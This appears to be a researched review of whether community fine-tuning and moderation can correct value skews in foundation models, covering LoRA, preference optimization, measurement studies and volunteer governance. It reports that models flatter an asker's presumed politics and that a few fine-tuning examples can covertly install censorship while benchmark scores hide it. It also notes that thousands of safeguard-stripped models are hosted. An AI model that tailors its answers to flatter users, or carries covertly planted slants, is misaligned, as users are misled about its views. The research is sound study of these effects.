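# Can community-run fine-tuning and moderation fix value skews in foundation models?

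## Community-built model variants and the skews they are meant to fix

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people then adapt to many uses. Chatbots run on such models, and people ask them about grief, marriage and politics. These questions rarely have a neutral answer, and the models' answers suit some people far better than others. A value skew is a gap between the values a model expresses and those of a stated reference population, the people a researcher has chosen to compare it with. Anyone may download and retrain many of these models, so volunteers could in principle close the gap themselves by building altered versions and moderating their use. Whether that can work depends partly on machine learning and partly on how volunteers govern their projects.

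*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented example to show how two groups of users can want different things from the same model. A user writes "I'm struggling with a loss," and one reply begins with a reminder that healing takes time, while another speaks of the strength that faith can bring. A model that offers only the first, secular reply has made no factual error, and many users will want that reply, but a religious user may find it cold. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, the English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues add that the models have learned about a wider range of values but default to some of them, which makes retraining look promising.

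### How a model comes by its defaults

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, or token, across trillions of tokens from web pages, papers and code. The pretrained model will continue a sermon or a clinic leaflet equally readily, but it needs fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, before it works well as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers supplied by the developer. In preference optimization, the developer supplies pairs of answers, marking the better one in each, and training makes answers like the better ones more likely. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that score well.

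Pretraining takes most of the time and money. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a family of models at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Training one of them, which has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights), took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors and cost an estimated $2.75 million. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 of those days, while all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine.

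A model's values can shift a good deal in those last nine days. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) tracked these shifts and found that different preference-optimization methods led to different values even when the preference data stayed the same. If some demographic groups are over-represented among the people who mark the answers, the model can also end up biased towards those groups' preferences, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). Less obviously, the candidate answers, which developers usually have a model write, can introduce a skew. If every candidate reply to the message about a loss offers secular comfort, a religious annotator who would prefer a religious reply can't choose one, and that preference never reaches the training data.

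### Open weights and cheap adapters

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and alone decides what to change. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine and alter it. A fully open release, such as Olmo 3, also includes the training data and code. Volunteers can get strong models this way. The UK government's AI institute put the best open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A variant is a published model made by changing another, which is called the upstream model.

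Changing every weight still takes serious hardware. A common rule of thumb is 16 gigabytes of graphics memory per billion parameters. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, apply it to a fairly small model of 8 billion parameters and get about 128 gigabytes, well beyond an ordinary home computer. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this expense. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and learns a correction to add to it, so that the model runs on

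W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning then adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, LoRA adjusts about 131,000, which is 128 times fewer. The thin matrices together make up an adapter, a file often 1–2% of the size of the model. One consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory is enough to train an adapter for a model of 7 billion parameters.

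*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments in which adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning did on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind on datasets too big for the adapter to absorb. A few thousand example conversations about bereavement would be well below that limit. One server can also keep many adapters for the same upstream model in memory and switch between them, so serving ten communities need not cost ten times as much as serving one.

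Pretraining is still expensive, so a volunteer who wants a differently balanced model has to start from one that a company or institute has chosen to release. The resulting model keeps everything from the original that the adapter does not override.

### Three activities under one name

People use "community-run" for at least three activities, and evidence about one of them is often poor evidence about the others.

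An individual with a graphics card can publish a model variant by training an adapter and uploading it to a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, without needing anyone's agreement. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records and found that models from unaffiliated users drew about 39% of downloads in 2025, those from community groups about 10%, and those from companies 37%, down from 69% in the years up to 2022. These figures include image generators and repackaged copies of other people's models, so they indicate who takes part but give little evidence of who is correcting value skews.

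These individuals sometimes join forces. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. One member posted a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but lacked the means to train bigger versions. Others donated computing power and trained it at 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, with no formal coordination. Nobody involved had to settle whose values the model should express. Forum members wanted reliability, privacy, room to experiment, and freedom from safety filters they found paternalistic. Lee and colleagues do not report representing a wider public as one of their motives.

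In other projects, an organised group supplies the data or rules. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public input into AI, helped three groups each write a constitution, a list of principles for a model to follow. The groups were Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers, and people returning to society after long prison terms. CIP's *Community Models* describes how members proposed principles and voted on them, and how the method kept only those with high support in every opinion group. The former prisoners wanted the model to put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer, a need that CIP thinks an outside panel of experts would probably have missed. The trial did not change the model's weights. The model checks a draft answer against the constitution and revises it before the user sees it, so the trial tests whether a group can write rules but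 does not test retraining.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples of groups that go further. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, has built open training corpora and whole models, and some researchers on African languages involve communities at every step from collecting data to training. The paper also notes that most developers have little incentive to share control with communities, which is a reason for a community to start from open weights instead of waiting for developers to involve it.

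Volunteers also moderate models. They may help decide which variants a site hosts, by reporting or removing them, or what a particular model may say, by writing the filters and instructions on a server they run. Moderation can stop a model from giving an answer to a given audience, but it cannot teach the model to give a better one.

### Three meanings of "fix"

The word "fix" is just as ambiguous. It can mean moving a model's average position, so that its usual answer is closer to the reference population's. It can mean widening the range of answers one model gives, so that the grieving user sees both kinds of comfort, either together or at different times. Or it can mean giving different groups different models, so that a religious community runs a variant that uses its language and everyone else keeps the existing model.

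A model can succeed on one of these and fail on another. Suppose half of a population wants religious comfort and half wants secular comfort, and a secular reply scores 1, a religious reply 0 and a balanced one 0.5. A model that always gives the balanced reply matches the population's average of 0.5 but gives nobody their first choice.

Researchers on "pluralistic alignment", which means making models serve people with differing values, make similar distinctions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes a 2024 scheme in which a model may present the range of reasonable answers, accept steering towards a particular perspective, or reproduce the distribution of views in a population. Reproducing a distribution is stricter than matching an average, as the model that always scores 0.5 shows. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a design that combines these aims, called Modular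 Pluralism. Small models for particular communities plug into one general model, and a new community can join without anyone retraining the general model.

The three aims require different amounts of agreement. Moving the average of a shared model requires people who disagree to settle on one target. Widening its range requires them to agree only on which answers are reasonable, though even that can be hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that pluralistic techniques make models favour particular viewpoints less, but that widely accepted ways of balancing competing views are hard to design. Separate variants require agreement only within each group, so they are the natural product of volunteer fine-tuning, but they do not change the skew of the model most people use.

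A simpler objection to separate variants is that the grieving user could just mention their faith in the prompt. CIP's trial gives this some support. All three groups finished their constitutions and got working chatbots, but members rarely used them, partly because anyone can steer an ordinary chatbot with a prompt. CIP concluded that collective rules matter most where no individual controls the system, such as a school district's tutoring software or a hospital's triage tool. Defaults also matter for people who would not think to ask for a different answer. Still, many community variants will not do better than a well-written prompt.

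### Why look at Wikipedia and Reddit

Volunteer groups have governed models for only a few years, but they have governed encyclopedias and forums for more than two decades, and much of that record is public. Wikipedia's volunteer administrators, chosen by other editors, can delete or lock pages and block accounts. Reddit's volunteer moderators set a forum's local rules, remove posts and ban users. On both sites, strangers have to agree on how to treat contested subjects and then enforce the agreement against people who reject it. A group governing a shared model would face the same two tasks.

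Hugging Face also resembles Wikipedia in how its content is produced. Scholars use the term "peer production" when people with diverse motives create knowledge goods through many small contributions. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) treats Wikipedia as peer production, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) approaches Hugging Face in the same way. Each language edition of Wikipedia writes and enforces its own policies and chooses its own leaders, with very little central governance. In the Croatian edition, a small group of administrators used that freedom to impose a far-right slant for years. Earlier work that Kharazian and colleagues cite found that most peer production projects become more oligarchic over time, as the first leaders consolidate their power.

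### A wiki and a model repository compared

The analogy with a wiki has limits. A wiki has one live page on each subject, so when editors settle a dispute, every reader of that page gets the result. A model repository holds many separate copies, and Hugging Face's *Models* page listed about 3.2 million models in late October 2026. Laufer and colleagues trace one IBM model through a family of 147, across five generations. The IBM model had 18 direct descendants, of which five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were compressed copies. Correcting a skew in one member of this family would leave the other 146 unchanged.

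Quietly slanting a model would be easier for a faction than slanting a wiki encyclopedia, because changes to a model are harder to inspect. Wiki software displays the old sentence beside the new one, so a person who knows the subject can judge an edit in seconds. Changing a model's weights alters millions of numbers, and the only practical way to learn how this affected the model's values is to question both versions and compare the answers. Documentation helps somewhat, but about a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues counted had no model card, the page that describes a model's uses and risks. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to about 40% in 2025.

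A bad variant is also harder to reverse than a bad edit. An editor can undo an edit in a moment, and the next reader sees the restored page. The maker of a variant can also go back, because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, but only on their own copy. Lee and colleagues note that there is no "undo button" for copies that other people have downloaded. Platforms also don't take down everything they could. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped of their safeguards were on the site in July 2026, and many remained in November (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

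The last difference, which favours the repository, is that leaving is easier. Editors who lose a dispute on Wikipedia can copy the articles and start a rival, but they can't take the name, the search ranking or the readers with them, so control of the original is worth fighting over. A person who dislikes a model variant can fine-tune another one the same week, and earlier research that Lee and colleagues cite describes users who move from model to model as newer ones appear. This ought to make capture less rewarding, but it may also remove the pressure to stay and argue, which is how a wiki arrives at a common text. People who copy a model's weights still don't get its audience. In Longpre and colleagues' data, a single group that repackages other developers' models, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16% of downloads of recent models. Control over channels like that one, or over the upstream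 models, may be worth more than control over any variant.

The record of volunteer projects suggests four predictions for community-run models, each of which these differences could weaken or strengthen:

1. Capture: in any project whose model attracts many users, a small group will gain lasting control of the rules and offices and turn the model towards its own views.
2. Norm drift: what a project tolerates, and what its variants express, will move away from the founders' aims without anyone deciding that it should.
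3. Labour: a few volunteers will do most of the upkeep, and the project's variants will go stale when those few stop.
4. Enforcement: volunteers' rules will hold where the volunteers control publication or access, and will fail on copies that other people have already downloaded.

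## How value skew is measured

Before a group can correct a model's values, it has to find out whose values they differ from and by how much. Researchers choose questions on which people disagree and collect answers from a sample of people and from the model, usually asking the model many times because its answers vary. They then code each answer as a category or a number and compare the two distributions, meaning the share of people's answers and of the model's answers that fall into each category.

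Classifying a model's answer is trivial when the model picks from a list. When it writes freely, researchers usually use another AI model to label the text's stance as support, neutral or oppose.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, a researcher asks a model 100 times whether state schools should set aside time for prayer. The possible answers are "yes" (scored 1), "let each school decide" (0.5) and "no" (0). The model gives 20 yeses, 50 middle answers and 30 noes, so its average score is 0.20 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.45. The researcher then compares this average with polls of three groups.

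| | Yes | Each school decides | No | Average | Model minus group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.45 | |
| All adults | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| Weekly worshippers | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 | −0.35 |
| Adults under 30 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.25 | +0.20 |

The model's answers on school prayer are the same in every comparison, but they are less supportive than the average adult's, far less supportive than worshippers' and more supportive than young adults'. If volunteers moved the model to the national average of 0.60, its gap with adults under 30 would widen from 0.20 to 0.35.

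Averages can also hide a gap, as with the model that gives every grieving user the balanced reply. Many researchers therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution you must move, and how far, to turn it into the other. To make the model's answers match those of all adults, you would move 10% of them from "no" to the middle and 20% from the middle to "yes". Each move covers half the scale, so the distance is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. Now suppose a model always answers "let each school decide" and the population splits evenly between "yes" and "no". Every answer has to move half the scale, so the distance is 0.5 even though the averages are equal.

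### From opinion polls to chatbot answers

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which set the pattern for measuring value skew. OpinionQA compares models' answers to questions from the Pew Research Center's US polls with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. The paper found that leading models were closer to educated liberals than to the general public. In the same year, Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to people in many countries with GlobalOpinionQA.

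The American result has held up. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) put 1,540 Pew questions to six newer models and measured each model's distance from Democratic-leaning respondents and from Republican-leaning respondents. Every model was closer to the Democrats, on 57–63% of all the questions and on 75–82% of the 293 that divided the parties most.

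Still, polls cover topics such as abortion and immigration, and it is unclear how people's views on these carry over to the answers they would like when they ask a chatbot for travel tips or help with emails. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked people to choose between chatbot answers. Their survey is part of a project called Community Alignment, which also produced a large public dataset of such choices.

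The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom", and each person judged 20 of them, nearly always in the main local language (half of the Indian sample used English). Every prompt came with four answers: two at opposite ends of a value dimension, one balanced between them, and the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, whose researchers led the study.

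The main analysis uses two value dimensions, which cover 70% of the prompts. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived both from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational values (reason, individual choice, acceptance of social change). The other runs from survival values (priority to economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as environmental protection, gender equality and a say in decisions). A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's average score on each dimension gave their position on a two-dimensional map.

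In each of the five countries, people were spread widely around the balanced middle, with a substantial share in each corner of the map. The countries looked much alike, so nearly all the disagreement was between people in the same country. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were so apolitical.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, 20 times each, and let them answer in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer that people had seen each answer fell on. In English, almost every score landed in the secular-rational and self-expression corner.

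The 41% figure comes from this map. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than every model tested, or both.

Asking a model again rarely produced the missing views. The researchers drew four answers at a time, the most that annotators usually see, and report that 60–80% of these sets contained no traditional or survival-oriented answer. The averages they plot across models are, if anything, higher, with about 85% of sets lacking a traditional answer and 70% lacking a survival-oriented one. Fine-tuning on sets like these did little to teach models the missing values.

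The skew was weaker in other languages. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models mostly stayed in the same corner but scattered more, and in Hindi some crossed to the traditional and survival side. When the researchers asked for an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model praised civic engagement and inclusivity in English but stressed free access and saving time in Hindi.

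The 41% probably overstates the mismatch, because the main analysis leaves out every time a person chose the default Llama answer. Americans did so 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave that side two of the four options. But an American who picked the default in most cases was presumably happy with it, and the analysis places that person on the map using only their other choices. With the defaults included, people's scores lean towards self-expression, though many remain on the survival side and the split between traditional and secular stays even.

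### Multiple choice and free text

Zhang and colleagues scored free text, which avoided a long-standing objection to value surveys of models. Most such surveys make the model name a category, often in a single token, and *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that the results may not carry over to longer answers. Researchers agree that the format changes the result but disagree about the direction. Of the studies reviewed in *GYROval* (2026), one found that models' multiple-choice answers become closer to random after correction for the order and labels of the options, while another found that cultural leanings grow stronger when the fixed options are removed.

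In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models from Google and Alibaba the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions that places people on an economic and a social axis. The models' positions shifted systematically when they reasoned in free text before choosing an option. The researchers also reconstructed the quiz's secret scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers. When the options are shuffled, a model that guesses or always picks the first one scores, on average, at the exact centre. A score near the centre can therefore mean that the model is moderate or that it is barely responding to the questions. Volunteers who damaged a model with clumsy fine-tuning could easily conclude that they had balanced it.

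One remedy is to count only the stances that stay the same when the question format changes. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) showed nine models 4,600 social media posts by politicians from 23 countries and measured each model's stance in seven ways. Five were multiple-choice questions, and the other two had the model write a reply to the post or a comment quoting it. The researchers dropped cases where a model's answers conflicted. The remaining answers still showed clear leanings, with most models supporting posts from Ukrainian politicians and opposing those from Russia's ruling party. Whether that is a skew depends on whose views the model ought to match.

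### Wording, language and the person asking

Wording is a bigger problem than format. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from early 2026 write about 74,000 passages for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages. They then placed each neutral passage on a scale between the same model's arguments for and against. Of the variation in where the neutral passages fell, 88% was among the ten prompts given to the same model in the same language on the same topic. Those prompts differed in genre and emphasis as well as phrasing, so some variation may be appropriate, since an editorial should perhaps not read like a news report. Even so, a single prompt is a very poor guide to a model's position.

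Of the other 12% of the variation, 62% had to do with the language of the prompt, 26% with the topic and only 12% with the choice of model. The effect of language changed from topic to topic, so a developer could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount for each language. Amayuelas and colleagues used only one translation of each phrase, so some of the apparent effect of language may come from their translators' choices. When the researchers checked one half of the data against the other, averages across all the models were stable, but scores for one model in one language on one topic were not. Community projects therefore need to test with many prompts in the language their members use.

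A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models 500 highly partisan questions and told them that the asker was a conservative Republican. The share of questions on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats' fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker was a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%. When told to guess which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured lean is flattery of an asker presumed to be a left-leaning academic. The sample of models is small, and the shift to the left may be smaller partly because models that already lean left have little room to move further. But a fixed ideology would not easily explain such a large shift to the right.

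The left lean appears when people ask questions without saying anything about themselves. A conservative who mentions their politics may never see it. If volunteers tuned a variant to look centrist on questions that include no information about the user, it might lean well to the right for that conservative.

### The AI judge

Free-text tests depend on how accurately the judge codes the answers. Checks against human coding have mostly put judges' accuracy between 80% and 92%. Zhang and colleagues' judge was right 80–84% of the time on traditional versus secular answers and 88–91% on survival versus self-expression. Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort answers into support, neutral and oppose, and agreed with its coding in 92 of 100 samples. Osman and colleagues' judge coded 31 of 35 replies correctly, but only 28 of 35 quoting comments.

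Grading errors that favour one side can make a model appear skewed, while errors spread evenly across both sides make a real skew harder to see. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which a model receives pairs of opposed requests, for instance to argue for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy, and an AI grader judges whether it helped equally well with both. Two graders from rival companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, agreed on 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The AI graders' agreement suggests they are consistent, but two models that miss the same things would also agree. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they differed most over Meta's Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but ignored the request.

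Amayuelas and colleagues ran a similar test and tried three judges on the same pairs. The share of pairs rated even-handed ranged from 86% to 97% depending on the judge. With all three, the uneven pairs were concentrated in the same topics, and the same side got the better help. An AI judge is therefore safer to use for comparing a variant with its upstream model than for establishing that either is unbiased.

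Human raters can check for skew without relying on any AI. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two coauthors had users rate models' answers. Users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral.

### Whether skews are shrinking

Political skew has shrunk on developers' own tests, but not clearly on other tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than its predecessors GPT-4o and o3 on roughly 500 questions, ranging from neutral to emotionally charged. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which uses paired requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and two Claude models scored 94–97%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

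Outside researchers have found less movement. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. In Törnberg and Schimmel's tests, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o got almost the same score on the Political Compass, well to the left. Of the six models they tested, the closest to the centre was Llama 4, the least even-handed model in Anthropic's test. The early-2026 models that Amayuelas and colleagues tested still gave unequal help on 14.5% of pairs, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. In those unequal pairs, the side arguing in favour got better help 11.5 times as often as the side arguing against.

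These results can all be true because the developers' tests check whether a model treats two sides alike, without comparing its answers to the views of any population. A model that argues equally well for and against school prayer gets a perfect score even in a country where 80% of people are on one side. A lower bias score therefore means that the model treats the two sides more equally, which many users will welcome, but not that it has moved closer to the views of any particular public.

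The trend for everyday values is unknown. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people and models only once, and developers have since replaced many of those models.

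## How fine-tuning moves a model's values

A group that has measured a gap still has to find training data that will close it, which is hard to predict. Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of several models throughout training, questioned each copy about contested subjects and recorded how the answers changed. They found that a dataset meant only to teach a model to follow instructions can change its stance on immigration, while tens of thousands of preference judgements can leave that stance almost unchanged.

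### Measuring movement during training

The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. The researchers dropped purely factual prompts, turned statements into questions and kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, religion and the death penalty, for a total of 550. Each saved copy of a model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supports the topic, is neutral or opposes it.

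A model's value on a topic T is the average of these probabilities over all its answers on that topic:

v(T) = average of [p(support), p(neutral), p(oppose)]

Suppose a model's answers on immigration average 0.30 for support, 0.50 for neutral and 0.20 for oppose, and that after some training they average 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The drift magnitude of a stance s is its later value minus its earlier one:

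M(s) = v(T, later)ₛ − v(T, earlier)ₛ

Support has risen by 0.15, while neutral has fallen by 0.10 and oppose by 0.05. The three changes always add up to zero because any increase in support must come from a decrease in neutral or oppose.

Drift time measures how early the change comes:

drift time = steps until the stance nears its highest or lowest level ÷ all steps in that phase of training

A stance "nears" its extreme when it comes within the extreme's 95% confidence interval. A drift time of 0.09 therefore means that when training was 9% complete, the stance had already moved about as far as it ever would.

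Neither formula includes a reference population, so volunteers would still have to compare the result with the people they want to serve.

### What example answers teach by accident

Bhatia and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to four pretrained models, Meta's Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). They trained each model on one of two popular public datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 examples from real English conversations between people and an OpenAI chatbot. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 examples of tasks and answers written by an older OpenAI model. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, but seldom to teach them values.

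The two datasets still shifted the models' stances differently. After fine-tuning on WildChat, the smaller Llama's neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the same model's neutral share rose by only 0.01, while its support for immigration rose by 0.15. The models had picked up the balance of stances in their training examples. Among examples that touched on the study's 11 topics, the researchers classified 72% of WildChat's as neutral and 67% of Alpaca's as supportive.

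In a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% resembled refusals, which few communities would want, and only 38% discussed the subject in a balanced way. Volunteers who fine-tune a model on old chat logs to make it fairer could easily teach it to avoid the subject instead.

### Why ordinary preference data changes little

The researchers then trained these fine-tuned models with preference optimization, using two more public datasets of about 61,000 pairs each, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They report that the stances the models learned in supervised fine-tuning mostly survived. They attribute this to a small "value gap", meaning that the preferred and rejected answers in a pair usually express nearly the same values. Most pairs differ in length, tone or style.

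Direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the three methods they tried, shows why the gap matters. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l to the same prompt, DPO adjusts the model to reduce

−log σ( β × [ log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l)) ] )

Here π(w) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer w, and π₀(w) is the probability it gave to w before this stage began. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant the trainer sets. The expression shrinks when w gains more probability, relative to where it started, than l does. If w and l are both paragraphs in favour of immigration, but w is crisp and l rambles, the model can reduce the expression by becoming crisper, and nothing in the pair pushes it towards or away from supporting immigration.

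The other two methods differ mainly in how they limit changes to the model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second model to score answers, then rewards the model being tuned for high scores and penalises it for straying from its starting point. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) doesn't compare the model with its starting point, and it changes the model less once the preferred answer is more likely than the rejected one by a set margin.

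Some of the study's detailed results show more change than its claim of "minimal to no value drift" suggests. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18, with nearly all of the increase coming from neutral answers. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20. Only DPO stayed within 0.13 on all three tabulated topics. SimPO's rise of 0.27 is larger than the 0.15 that the researchers treat as a real effect of Alpaca. Ordinary preference data may usually be a weak way to change a model's values, but volunteers who use it for another purpose should still check whether those values changed.

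To test preference optimization with a large value gap between answers, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. They marked the supporting answers as better in one experiment and the opposing answers as better in another. They then trained the smaller Llama, which they had already trained on WildChat, on each set of labels. DPO raised the model's support for immigration by 0.53 with the first set and its opposition by 0.46 with the second. SimPO raised support by 0.15, and PPO hardly changed the model's stance in either direction.

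The researchers conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already favours and moves it only partway towards one it does not. That fits the results on immigration better than those on abortion, where DPO made a mostly neutral model strongly favour whichever side the labels favoured, raising support by 0.84 or opposition by 0.90. The PPO result may not be general either. For models that started from Alpaca, the appendix lists PPO shifts of up to 0.54, but the magnitudes are exactly the same for Llama and Qwen, which looks like a copying error.

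Volunteers need pairs of answers that really disagree. By training a small model on such pairs with DPO, they could move its values a long way on a chosen topic, but they could just as easily overshoot.

### Starting from a finished assistant

Volunteers often start with a downloaded assistant that its developer has already fine-tuned, whereas Bhatia and colleagues started with pretrained models that had no settled way of answering questions. The first examples used to fine-tune such a model may have an unusually large effect, and the same examples might change an already fine-tuned assistant less.

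Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *R1dacted* that fine-tuning can easily shift finished assistants too. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 assistant on 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning, plus a few questions about Taiwan with censored answers, meaning stock replies that praise or repeat the Chinese government's position. With 30 censored examples, about 3% of the training set, the model censored its answers to 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82%, and with ten that all used the same refusal sentence, it censored 98.5%.

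The model's scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, so a volunteer who checked only standard benchmarks would have missed the change. As the researchers added Taiwan examples, the model also censored more questions on other subjects that are sensitive in China, and it more often answered science questions without reasoning first. Qwen may have been an easy case, since its Chinese developer could already have trained it on similar positions, but one person could write thirty examples in an afternoon.

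### Preferences for answers that nobody was shown

Teaching a model a stock reply is easier than teaching it what a varied group of people would like to hear. To teach it what people would like, most projects would collect their preferences among sample answers, but people can't choose an answer they aren't shown. For example, a religious annotator who sees only secular replies to a message about grief can't choose a religious one, and no training method can recover that missing preference afterwards.

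Drawing more answers from the same model is an inefficient remedy. As a rough illustration, if each answer independently has a 4% chance of expressing traditional values, a set of four will include a traditional answer about 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15), which is the average that Zhang and colleagues measured across their 21 models. Raising that figure to 60% would require each annotator to read more than 20 answers per prompt.

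Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four answers at once and to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes similar ones less likely. The instruction named no particular values, yet the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

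They then tested whether the extra variety helped models learn. They took about 5,500 training prompts from PRISM and collected candidate answers in three ways: independently from one Llama model, independently from 21 models, and together from one Llama model with the new instruction. GPT-4o played the part of an annotator with consistent tastes, who always picked, for example, the most traditional answer available. The researchers used these choices to adapt two finished Llama assistants by four methods:

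- prompting, which put ten of the annotator's past choices in front of each new question and changed no weights
- supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers
- DPO on the chosen and rejected answers, after supervised fine-tuning
- group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against the average of several, also after supervised fine-tuning

Finally, GPT-4o compared each adapted model with the original on 608 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means the adapted model's answers were no closer to the desired values than the original's. These are the results for the larger Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters.

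| Method | Desired values | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Deliberately different answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Traditional | 51% | 52% | 59% |
| | Survival | 43% | 52% | 53% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Traditional | 50% | 54% | 71% |
| | Survival | 52% | 60% | 78% |
| DPO | Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| | Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
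| GRPO | Traditional | 62% | 59% | 79% |
| | Survival | 57% | 62% | 88% |

A model trained with DPO learned nothing about traditional values from one model's independent answers, and very little from the answers of 21 models. It won 82% of comparisons when it was trained on answers from a single model instructed to make them different. This helps volunteers, who can change an instruction far more easily than they can get access to 21 models.

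Ten past choices in a prompt did little for traditional or survival values, although they worked well for self-expression (86%), which the model already leaned towards. A model does not easily infer an unusual preference from a few choices. These results do not refute the objection that a user could simply prompt for different values, because a user who states their faith outright gives the model a much clearer signal than ten examples do.

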